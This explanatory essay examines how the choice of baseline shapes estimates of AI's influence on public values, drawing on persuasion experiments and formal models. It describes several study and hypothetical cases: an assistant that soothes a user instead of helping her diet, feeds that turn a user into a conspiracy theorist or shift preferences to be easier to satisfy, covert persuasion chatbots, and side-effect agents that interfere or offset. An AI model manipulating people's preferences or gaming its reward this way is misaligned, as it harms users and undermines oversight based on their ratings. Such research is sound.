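# Choosing a baseline for judging AI's influence on public values

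## Why does judging AI's influence on public values need a baseline?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. These systems also affect what people want and value. Chatbots answer questions and help write texts, personal assistants handle errands and correspondence, and recommendation feeds select what users see. To judge how far AI has moved a society's values, we need a baseline to compare its present values with, such as what the public thought before AI tools became common or what it would think now if they had never arrived. Different baselines give different answers, and one that works well for estimating AI's influence can be a poor guide to the values AI systems should follow.

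### Values, preferences and alignment targets

Alignment researchers use the word "values" loosely. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, cite a review of 94 papers, of which 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences in place of values. They define values as desirable end states or ways of acting that matter to a person across situations and guide what that person does. Preferences are rankings of particular options, and they depend on the person's values and goals. In their example, a student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency, and a digital assistant refuses because its user has always refused such requests. The assistant had a full record of the user's past choices but missed the values behind them, and the user would have granted this request out of care for the student.

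A poll on a single policy gives fairly indirect evidence about people's values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values. If so, a preference can change while the values behind it stay the same. Support for a carbon tax may rise because people have come to care more about the climate, or only because they now expect the tax to cost them less. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, place values at the most abstract of four layers of preference, above passing wants, practical goals and commitments of identity, and describe them as relatively persistent.

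Collective values are what a population holds to be good, right or important, and its surveys, votes, laws and practices provide evidence of them. An alignment target is the set of values or preferences that developers build an AI system to serve. Targets range from narrow to broad. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Some developers consult the public. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave) and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements.

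### A standard that moves

Developers can consult the public to find a target for their AI systems, but the results are harder to rely on once those systems have changed the public. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for this problem, in which an AI system's actions may influence the preferences and values by which people later evaluate it. He gives the example that widespread contact with AI may gradually make a society more willing to accept AI systems that act for themselves. Suppose developers then ask the public how much their systems should do unprompted, and people favour more than they used to. The developers adjust the target, and the systems now look well aligned. Even if the sampling and questions were faultless, the survey is not an independent check, because the systems helped to form the standards by which people judge them.

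The same thing can happen to one person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who for health reasons asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about health achieves this better than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up with a bad diet and no regrets. The outcome is horrifying by her initial preferences, even though the assistant has done its job by her final ones. Her contentment cannot settle which preferences should have authority, because relying on it would already assume that her final ones do.

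Companies now collect the public's wishes from people who already live with AI. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document that the company updates as it learns about user preferences and receives public feedback. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked users of the company's Claude models in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. These are sensible ways to learn what people want today, but they cannot show what the same people would have wanted had they never used AI.

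Influence is not wrong in itself. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that people can consent to this, for example by asking a recommender system to nudge them towards learning more mathematics. Whether and how much AI has changed a society's values is a separate question from whether anyone should object.

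### Influence is a comparison

"AI has influenced public values" seems to mention only AI and the public. It has a third term, usually left unspoken. The statistician Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Take some unit, which might be a person or a whole country. Write Y(t) for the outcome if the unit undergoes treatment t, and Y(c) for the outcome if the same unit undergoes the alternative c. The effect of t is then

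Y(t) − Y(c).

For a country where AI is in wide use, Y(t) is roughly what surveys find today. The baseline c could be a world without chatbots, a world without chatbots or machine-learned recommendation feeds, or a world with the same products designed differently. All of these are legitimate comparisons, and they may give different effects, so we can't calculate Y(t) − Y(c) until someone specifies c. Experimenters also have to name their alternative. For example, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports AI's effects on belief relative to those of flip cards.

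An analyst can name the alternative but cannot observe what would have happened under it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. A ten-year-old who spent the year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also have spent it on the standard one. An experimenter with many pupils can assign some to each programme and compare averages, but an analyst studying one country has no second copy of it and must substitute another number, b, for the missing Y(c). Any error in b carries over to the estimate of AI's influence, so if b is four points too low, the estimate is four points too high.

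The most convenient choice of b is an earlier measurement, but change since that measurement is not the same as AI's influence, though people often treat it that way. Values can change without AI, and AI can also have an influence when measured values stay the same. Kanwal and Tran cite large cross-national surveys in which values differ between generations, with close links to economic security and stable institutions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a person's values as shifting for four reasons: random exploration, the pull of neighbours, learning from the social environment, and the pull of a personal AI assistant. A before-and-after comparison does not separate these four effects.

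AI can also influence values by keeping them from changing. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a hypothetical world in which the Dartmouth Summer Research Project, the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field, produced AI, aligned it to the values of the time and deployed it as widely as today's language models. The worry is lock-in, where values stay fixed because the systems that serve them also hold them in place. Opinion in that world might have barely moved since 1956. Comparing opinion then and now would put AI's influence near zero, even though AI had kept opinion from changing.

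### Measuring and authorising

People want baselines to estimate how much AI has changed values (the measuring use) and to decide which values should count, for example as an alignment target or as grounds for a law (the authorising use). An estimate of influence can be right or wrong, even if it is hard to check. Giving values authority requires a further argument for why anyone should defer to the values these people hold under these conditions.

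The theory of coercion has a similar split. A threat proposes to make someone worse off than they would be in some hypothetical situation, and an offer proposes to make them better off. According to Kiener's *Coercion*, Robert Nozick called this situation the baseline, and distinguished a statistical baseline (what would normally happen) from a moral one (what morality requires). In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some act. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings and no slavery. Nozick thought the right baseline was whichever of the two courses of events the slave preferred. Alan Wertheimer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, held that several baselines are useful and that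 the choice depends on what is at issue in the claim. The parallel with AI is loose, since the authorising use concerns whose values count as well as what morality demands. But the case shows how two people who agree on every fact can still reach opposite verdicts because they use different baselines.

A baseline can help measure AI's influence on public values without showing whether that influence is good. Suppose researchers knew exactly what a society would value today without AI. That would be a nearly ideal baseline for measuring influence. But the society might have kept a rule that shuts some group out of public life, and the fact that it would have kept the rule is no reason to follow it. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) makes the related point that majorities have endorsed exclusionary norms, and it distinguishes the legitimacy of the process that produces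 a norm from the quality of the norm. *Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting how far an AI system may move a person's preferences away from a reference course. It similarly argues that a reference course without intervention suits the aim of limiting manipulation, but is not enough where existing preferences already involve discrimination, addiction or violence.

The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose that people with full information and time to think would all reject a practice that most people have defended for centuries. Their considered verdict may have real authority, but it is useless as a measure of AI's influence, because the gap between their current and considered views existed long before AI.

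### The candidates

The no-AI counterfactual is the set of values a society would hold now if nobody had deployed AI systems in it. No one can poll such a society, so researchers look for stand-ins, such as regions where few people use AI.

A snapshot baseline is public values as surveys recorded them at a fixed date. The date is usually before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought language models into wide use.

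Natural drift is the change in values that would supposedly have happened without AI influence. An analyst who uses it as a baseline extends the trend from earlier surveys to the present, so the baseline changes over time.

AI-free deliberation is structured discussion among citizens, as in a citizens' assembly, in which no AI system informs, moderates or summarises the discussion. The absence of AI has to be stated because some proposals have AI systems carry out the discussion. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes one such proposal, Jan Leike's "simulated deliberative democracy", in which people supply their values and AI systems do most of the deliberating.

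Idealised reflection, a standard from moral philosophy, refers to the values people would reach with full information, clear thinking and enough time. No survey records these values.

One could also use the current values of people who grew up with AI assistants as the baseline. These people form a cohort, a group born in the same period who experience the same events and technologies at the same age. Unlike their parents, they have no values from before AI to return to.

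A process test does without a reference point and judges a change of values by how it came about.

### An invented example

In an invented example, 60% of adults in a country now support a contested policy, up from 48% in a 2021 survey. Surveys from before 2022 showed support already rising, and extending that trend to the present gives 54%. In regions where few people use AI, support is 57%. A citizens' assembly that worked without AI finished with 51% in favour. Among people who grew up with AI assistants, support is 74%. Subtracting each of the other figures from the present 60% gives an estimate of AI's influence if that figure is the baseline.

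| Reference point | Support | Implied AI influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 survey (snapshot baseline) | 48% | 12 points |
| Pre-2022 trend extended to now (natural drift) | 54% | 6 points |
| Regions with little AI use (stand-in for the no-AI counterfactual) | 57% | 3 points |
| Citizens' assembly (AI-free deliberation) | 51% | 9 points |
| People who grew up with AI assistants | 74% | none |

The estimates are all calculated correctly, but the largest is four times the smallest because each makes a different assumption about what the public would think without AI. Support is 12 points higher than in 2021, and attributing all 12 points to AI assumes that support would otherwise have stayed at 48%. The 6-point estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued, and the 3-point estimate assumes that the low-use regions show what the whole country would think without AI. The 9-point estimate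 assumes that a public without AI would have reached the same level of support as the assembly.

The cohort's 74% cannot be used to estimate AI's influence. Subtracting it from 60 gives minus 14, but reading that as AI's influence would treat the people with the most exposure to AI as if they showed what people think without it. The 14-point gap between this cohort and the public as a whole is real, but it mixes the effect of AI with the effects of youth and everything else the cohort has lived through. An estimate would require knowing what these same people would think if they had grown up without assistants. No earlier survey can show that, because they had no settled opinions before AI reached them. The 74% does raise the question of how much authority their view should have.

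A change of baseline can also matter more for one use than for the other. Suppose a developer wants an AI system to follow the majority view on the policy. Switching from the trend (54%) to the low-use regions (57%) halves the estimate of AI's influence, but both figures are majorities. Switching from the 2021 survey (48%) to the assembly (51%) reduces the estimate only from 12 points to 9, but it turns a minority into a majority.

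## What has AI been shown to do to people's values, and compared with what?

Randomised experiments give the strongest evidence of AI's effect on people's views, because each one includes its own baseline. Researchers randomly assign people either to talk with a persuasive chatbot or to do something else, and the second group's average is the baseline. The estimate is reliable only for that comparison, and what the second group does usually involves AI too.

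### Opinions on political issues

The largest experiments concern opinions on policy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Some talked with an AI system that argued for the stance, and others with a human persuader, such as a champion debater or a professional canvasser. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

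The researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them gave new ratings. In this group, AI's effect relative to the neutral chat had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The size of AI's effect also depends heavily on the comparison, since the initial effect was 12.9 points relative to small talk with a chatbot but only 5.6 relative to a human arguing the same case. The smaller number is the relevant one for judging what AI adds to ordinary campaigning.

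Participants in such studies have agreed to hear an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no policy question, that is a shift of 1 percentage point compared with 21.

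According to the paper, survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into an open argument. That seems right for deliberate persuasion on a single policy. But the result does not mean that eight weeks of chatbot use leaves opinions unchanged, because the comparison group also used a chatbot for those eight weeks. Subtracting one group's results from the other's removes any effect that ordinary use had on both.

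A poll could easily miss some of AI's effects, because a person who still backs the same policy, but less firmly, gives the same answer as before. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether chatbots could strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration, using a comparison group that had a non-political conversation. People became less confident in their views for up to 21 days, and the researchers found no sign that AI could make them more confident.

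Conversely, AI can change people's behaviour with little change in their attitudes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, studied 14,779 UK adults, again with a neutral AI chat as the control. In their second experiment, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 points, while support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. AI could therefore mobilise people to sign petitions without changing their values, even though the signatures would look like evidence of what the public values.

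### From opinions to values

A person's opinion on a policy can change while the values behind it stay the same, as in the earlier example of the carbon tax. Much of the opinion change in the persuasion experiments may be of this kind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues counted about 37 checkable factual claims in a typical AI conversation. When they limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, the count fell to about 12 and the AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared. People who change their minds after reading many factual claims may have changed only their beliefs about what a policy would do.

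Three experiments measured something closer to values. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight scenes from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one scene, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. After four of the scenes, participants spent five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. After the other four, they chatted with a neutral chatbot about topics such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven participants rated the scenes again two weeks later.

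When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 after two weeks. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.49 to 7.10, and was 6.97 after two weeks. Ratings in the control condition stayed near 5.4. The researchers also calculated an overall persuasion index by dividing each change in the intended direction by the initial rating. The index was only 0.087 immediately afterwards, compared with −0.020 for the control scenes, and 0.158 two weeks later, compared with 0.030. The reported immediate effect size (Cohen's d, a difference measured in standard deviations) was 0.181 for the index, but 0.735 to 1.576 for the separate directions.

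The same conversations thus seem to have had both a small effect and a very large one. This is partly because the index combines attempts to shift ratings in both directions. All 47 returning participants had rated some scene above 5, but only 26 had rated any below 5, so the average mostly reflects attempts to make people more lenient. Those attempts had a proportionally smaller effect, lowering ratings from 7.49 to 7.10 (about 5%), while attempts in the other direction raised them from 3.19 to 4.44 (39%).

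The rest of the gap comes from the printed effect sizes, which do not fit the paper's significance tests. For the strict direction, the average change was 1.25 points. The printed d of 1.576 fits the reported p-value only if it is the standard deviation of that change, which would make the effect size 1.25 / 1.576, or about 0.79. The same correction gives about 0.54 for leniency, and the test statistic for the index implies about 0.49. All three effects are moderate to fairly large, and they are now consistent with each other. The paper's claim that the effect grew over two weeks relies on the same misprinted numbers, and the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken straight after the chat.

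It is also somewhat unclear how much of the shift lasted. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift using control scenes with similarly high or low initial ratings. Those ratings did not drift during the session, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, ratings of the high-rated control scenes fell, while ratings of the scenes the chatbot had argued about held steady. Teng and colleagues interpret this steadiness as lasting persuasion. But the gap between the two sets of scenes must have narrowed, and part of the two-week change would probably have happened without the chatbot.

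Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, looked at broader habits of moral judgment. In their first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of two chatbots, one reasoning from moral rules and the other from consequences. The groups had matched closely a week earlier. After the discussions, they differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they leaned towards rules and by 0.98 in how much they leaned towards consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. The experiment compared the two chatbots with each other, so the gaps show how far two designs can pull people apart. Without a group that worked through the dilemmas alone, it is harder to say how far either design moved people from where they would have been. The follow-up also reused the 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered arguments without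 adopting a new outlook.

Only Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, used a standard questionnaire about values in general. They gave 200 US adults three real dilemmas that strangers had posted online. For each one, participants wrote advice and then filled in part of the questionnaire. No AI was involved in the first and third dilemmas. For the second, 150 people talked it through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything, and 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The estimate is a difference-in-differences, meaning the change in one group minus the change in the other:

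(chat after − chat before) − (reading after − reading before)

The difference between participants who chatted and those who read was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51). The chats had moved people towards personal interests and away from social ones, although nobody had tried to persuade them of anything. By the third dilemma, in the same half-hour session, the difference was close to zero. Roughly a third of that narrowing came from the readers, who had also drifted towards personal interests.

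Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting hierarchy of values, which usually changes over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgment. They found changes in these active priorities. None of these three experiments followed anyone for much more than two weeks, and the policy experiments suggest that much of the effect can fade over the following months.

### One more exposure or AI's presence

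None of the comparison groups lived without AI.

| Experiment | Comparison group | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Neutral chat with ChatGPT | 5 to 10 months |
| Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla | Unmodified chatbot | End of 8 weeks |
| Teng and colleagues | Neutral chat, same people | 2 weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues | A chatbot with the rival moral theory | 2 weeks |
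| Rahman and colleagues | Fixed AI-written text | Next task |

The participants had also encountered AI long before they signed up. Those in the Hong Kong study had used generative AI for about 26 months on average. Replacing the neutral chat with a blank page would not have removed this earlier exposure.

Some notation makes the problem clearer. Write Y(1, A) for a person's view after a persuasive AI conversation in a society where AI is in wide use, and Y(0, A) for that person's view in the same society without the conversation. Write Y(0, N) for the view they would hold, again without the conversation, had nobody deployed AI. The total difference AI has made to the person who had the conversation is then

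Y(1, A) − Y(0, N) = [Y(1, A) − Y(0, A)] + [Y(0, A) − Y(0, N)].

The experiments estimate the effect of one more exposure to AI. They leave out the effect AI has already had on people through their own earlier use, the AI-written text they have read and friends who got their opinions from a chatbot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for a policy would be 50% without AI, is 60% in the control group and rises to 63% after a persuasive chat with AI. The experiment would correctly measure an effect of 3 points, but AI's total effect would be 13 points.

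Multiplying the effect of one conversation, as measured in an experiment, by the number of conversations people have does not give AI's influence on society. One more conversation might have little effect because people have already heard what chatbots say, even if AI's influence on society is large. Or each conversation might have a large effect, but different AI systems might push people in different directions, so the effects largely cancel out.

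AI can also reach people who never use it, which is called spillover. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft or improve social media posts from human-written text on contested topics, with instructions to preserve the meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and compared the AI version with the original. The models shifted the texts in consistent directions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. The study measured only the opinions expressed in the texts. The original writers took no part, and someone whose post comes out more enthusiastic may still believe what they did before.

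Their readers, however, respond to the post. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this with a network in which each person repeatedly averages their original opinion with the opinions they see others express. In the simplest version, AI turns an opinion x into

mx + (1 − m)ν,

where ν is the opinion that the AI treats as neutral and a lower m means a stronger pull towards it. Suppose that everyone starts at 0.50, gives their original opinion a weight of 0.2 and sees posts altered with m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. A single rewrite moves a post from 0.50 to 0.53. Readers then shift a little, their own posts start from a higher point, and the AI moves those up as well. The process settles at about 0.59, almost three times the initial shift. The researchers measured the bias in the texts, whereas its spread is a prediction of the model. If the prediction is right, a randomised experiment inside this network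 would miss the shift, because the treated and control groups read the same feeds.

Researchers can also study AI's effects by taking it away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked more than thirty AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for either fourteen days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and people met others in person more often. The study did not measure values. A similar one could, but it would compare people with and without an assistant in the same society. Participants would still have used AI for years beforehand, and their colleagues, friends and news sources would keep using it.

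## How do formal models of AI influence set the reference point?

In a mathematical model, unlike in any of these experiments, researchers can run the same world twice, with and without an AI system. AI safety researchers have built several such models, mostly to work out how to train systems that leave people or their surroundings alone. They had to define "alone" exactly, and their definitions resemble several of the candidate baselines. The results are theorems and toy simulations, so they are not evidence of how real people respond to AI, but they show what can go wrong with each baseline once a system optimises against it.

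### Three baselines for side effects

The simplest of these models is about objects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, asked how to stop an AI agent from doing needless damage while it carries out a task. An agent crossing a room should walk round a vase, and nobody wants to list in advance everything it might break. Their solution subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

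r − β · d(state; baseline).

The reward for the task is r, d is the distance between the current state of the world and a baseline state, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the little time the agent would save by walking through a vase, but not the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

An obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the belt. But if the customer eats the sushi, that is an irreversible change from the starting state. Under two of the three distance measures they tried, the agent took the sushi off the belt, which they call interference. The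 third measure avoided this only because its penalty was at the maximum whatever the agent did. A system penalized for any departure from the public opinion of 2021 would similarly have a reason to stop people from changing their minds on their own.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. This baseline causes a problem when the belt carries a vase that will break at the end and the agent is rewarded for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. With most of the distance measures, the agent learned to take the vase off the belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, a behavior called offsetting.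 If an AI tutor had helped people to lose a prejudice, the same penalty would give it a reason to bring the prejudice back.

Offsetting is a problem for training a system but not for measuring its influence. The inaction baseline correctly identifies what the agent changed in both cases, since the agent did not cause the customer to eat the sushi and did save the vase.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase off the belt. At the next step the vase is safe in both worlds, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. This works because the baseline includes the effects of everything the agent has already done, but that also makes it a poor measure of total influence. Suppose AI raises support for a policy by 1 point a year for ten years, and the increases last.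 Measured against this baseline in yearly steps, AI's influence is 1 point every year, even when the total has reached 10.

A stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, can also miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later. At the first comparison, the vase is intact whether or not the agent acted. By the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the vase being on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use rollouts, which simulate both cases into the future with the agent inactive from then on. The vase breaks only in the future where the agent put it on the belt, so the agent is penalized for that action.

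Rollouts also link the stepwise baseline to the inaction baseline. Write V(k) for the outcome at some fixed later date if the agent acts for k steps and then stops. In a world without chance events, the rollouts for step k compare V(k) with V(k − 1), and adding these differences over n steps gives

[V(1) − V(0)] + … + [V(n) − V(n − 1)] = V(n) − V(0),

which is the total effect compared with never having acted. An analyst with a complete record of AI's yearly effects, including the delayed ones, could therefore recover its total influence. The latest year's figure alone would not be enough.

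The distance measure matters as well as the baseline. One of the three measures depended only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline state, so it gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

### A person whose preferences change

Vases do not have opinions about what happens to them. Carroll and colleagues, whose example of Alice and her diet appeared earlier, model an AI system that can change the person who judges it. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward), which has a single fixed reward function. Their dynamic-reward version has five parts:

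- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person
- A, the actions open to the AI system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads from world state s and cognitive state θ to s′ and θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the rating that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step

The person's cognitive state, θ, changes according to a rule that includes the AI's action, so the AI can affect the ratings it later receives. A person in one cognitive state can also rate what happens to them in another, as when someone sober judges how they behave when drunk. Because current methods of learning what people want cannot cleanly separate preferences from beliefs and emotions, θ covers all three, and a change in θ is not always a change in values.

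To define influence, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has an inaction policy, π_noop, which always does nothing. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) The person's cognitive state may still change under this policy, and the natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the courses it could take. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

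P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop),

where H is the number of steps. This is Holland's comparison again, with the whole course of a person's mind as the outcome. It covers accidental influence as well as deliberate influence. It also covers a system that stops someone from changing. But it only gives a yes or a no, and a tiny difference counts as much as a complete conversion. Estimating how much influence there was would also require a measure of distance.

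In their main example, a feed can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His ratings depend on which state he is in:

| Bob's state | Feed does nothing | Feed shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each given in the state he is in at the time. Doing nothing for H steps earns 10H. Showing conspiracy theories at every step costs 100 the first time and earns 100 each time after that, for a total of

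−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and influencing Bob scores 0. Over three, influencing him scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and the gap grows with every further step. The best policy is then to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way, although he would initially have hated the idea. Bob never becomes a conspiracy theorist in the natural reward evolution, so this correctly counts as influence under the definition.

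Carroll and colleagues then apply the same numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people who object to what happened to Bob would be glad about what happened to Diana. The two cases have the same natural evolution and the same departure from it, so any formula that uses only this structure gives the same result for both. The inaction baseline can show that both people were influenced, but deciding whether the influence was acceptable requires information from outside the model.

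### Whose ratings should count?

A developer still has to train the system on someone's ratings. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. Five of them are relevant to choosing a baseline.

The initial-reward objective scores every step by R_θ₀, the ratings of the person as they were at the start. If Bob starts in his natural state, the best policy is not to influence him. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one, and to make him one again if he recovers. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because by then he would still want conspiracy content.

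A system that sticks to someone's original preferences can also change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it and would hate living as one. A system that follows his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though the poet he becomes rates every step at −10.

The natural-shifts objective allows for change that would have happened anyway. At each step it weights the possible ratings by how likely the person would have been to hold them without the system:

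Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t₊₁).

Of the eight objectives, this one comes closest to serving the values people would have had without AI, but it still works out badly for Derek. Without the system, he would have kept his ambition and never acted on it. The objective therefore uses the ambitious Derek's ratings, and the system pushes him into poetry. This shows that a system can follow uninfluenced preferences faithfully and still influence people a great deal. The objective also gives no weight to any improvement in people's preferences beyond what would have happened without the system.

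The constrained objective rules out influence directly by maximising the person's current ratings only among policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged. Under this constraint, Derek does not take up poetry and Bob is safe. But in most of the paper's examples, the only policy that meets the constraint is to do nothing. The constraint would also forbid a good tutor or therapist, whose purpose is to change how people think.

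With the privileged-reward objective, the developer picks one cognitive state θ* as the correct one and uses its ratings throughout. Theories of ideal reflection fit this objective, since θ* could be the person's state when calm and fully informed. But the result depends on the developer's choice, and choosing the influenced Bob's state would give him conspiracy theories forever. An ideal θ* may also be a state that nobody can reach, in which case the developer cannot collect ratings from anyone in it. Even a good choice does not guarantee that the system will lead people towards θ*, as Derek's case shows.

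Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is to require that a policy be unambiguously desirable. Every version of the person that the system could bring about must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction:

E_π[Σ_t R_θ] ≥ E_π_noop[Σ_t R_θ] for every θ in Θ.

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it couldn't swap for another of them that pleases some versions more and none less. Inaction is now a baseline for outcomes and no longer determines whose values count. The rule works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. For Bob, the rule permits only inaction, because in his natural state he rates inaction above everything else. In effect, every possible self has a veto, including selves that only the AI could create, so the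 system can do less when they disagree more.

### What counts as doing nothing?

Most of these definitions depend on an inaction policy, and it is often unclear what that would be. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee that would have spilled in the crash anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but it is hard to define a default like that in a way that also works for other tasks.

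A recommendation feed has a similar problem, because it has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They also list "neutral" baselines used in research on how social media amplifies content, such as newest-first feeds, other recommender systems, random recommendations and no platform.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper with the same lead author, uses a feed that picks items at random to represent no influence. This feed replaces the researchers' ideal comparison, which would be with people who could take in all the available content and fully control how their preferences developed, because no such people exist. The researchers simulated users of several systems and scored the items those users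 chose separately against their preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with the random feed.

| System | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans for the long term, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

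The system that planned for the long term scores best when its own users judge it, but worst of the three by either of the other standards, because it had moved users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The penalised system, trained on all three scores with equal weight, lost some engagement but did far better on the other two. The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so the numbers do not indicate how much real feeds manipulate people. They do show that users' current satisfaction can rise while the system does worse by every standard it has not influenced.

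A random feed also influences users. In this simulation, their preferences drifted under the random feed too, in roughly the opposite direction to where the unpenalised systems pushed them. A random feed selects items without any aim, but people still respond to what they see. It is therefore a reasonable baseline for the effect of a system's choices, but a weaker one for the effect of having a feed at all.

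### Keeping the baseline out of the system's reach

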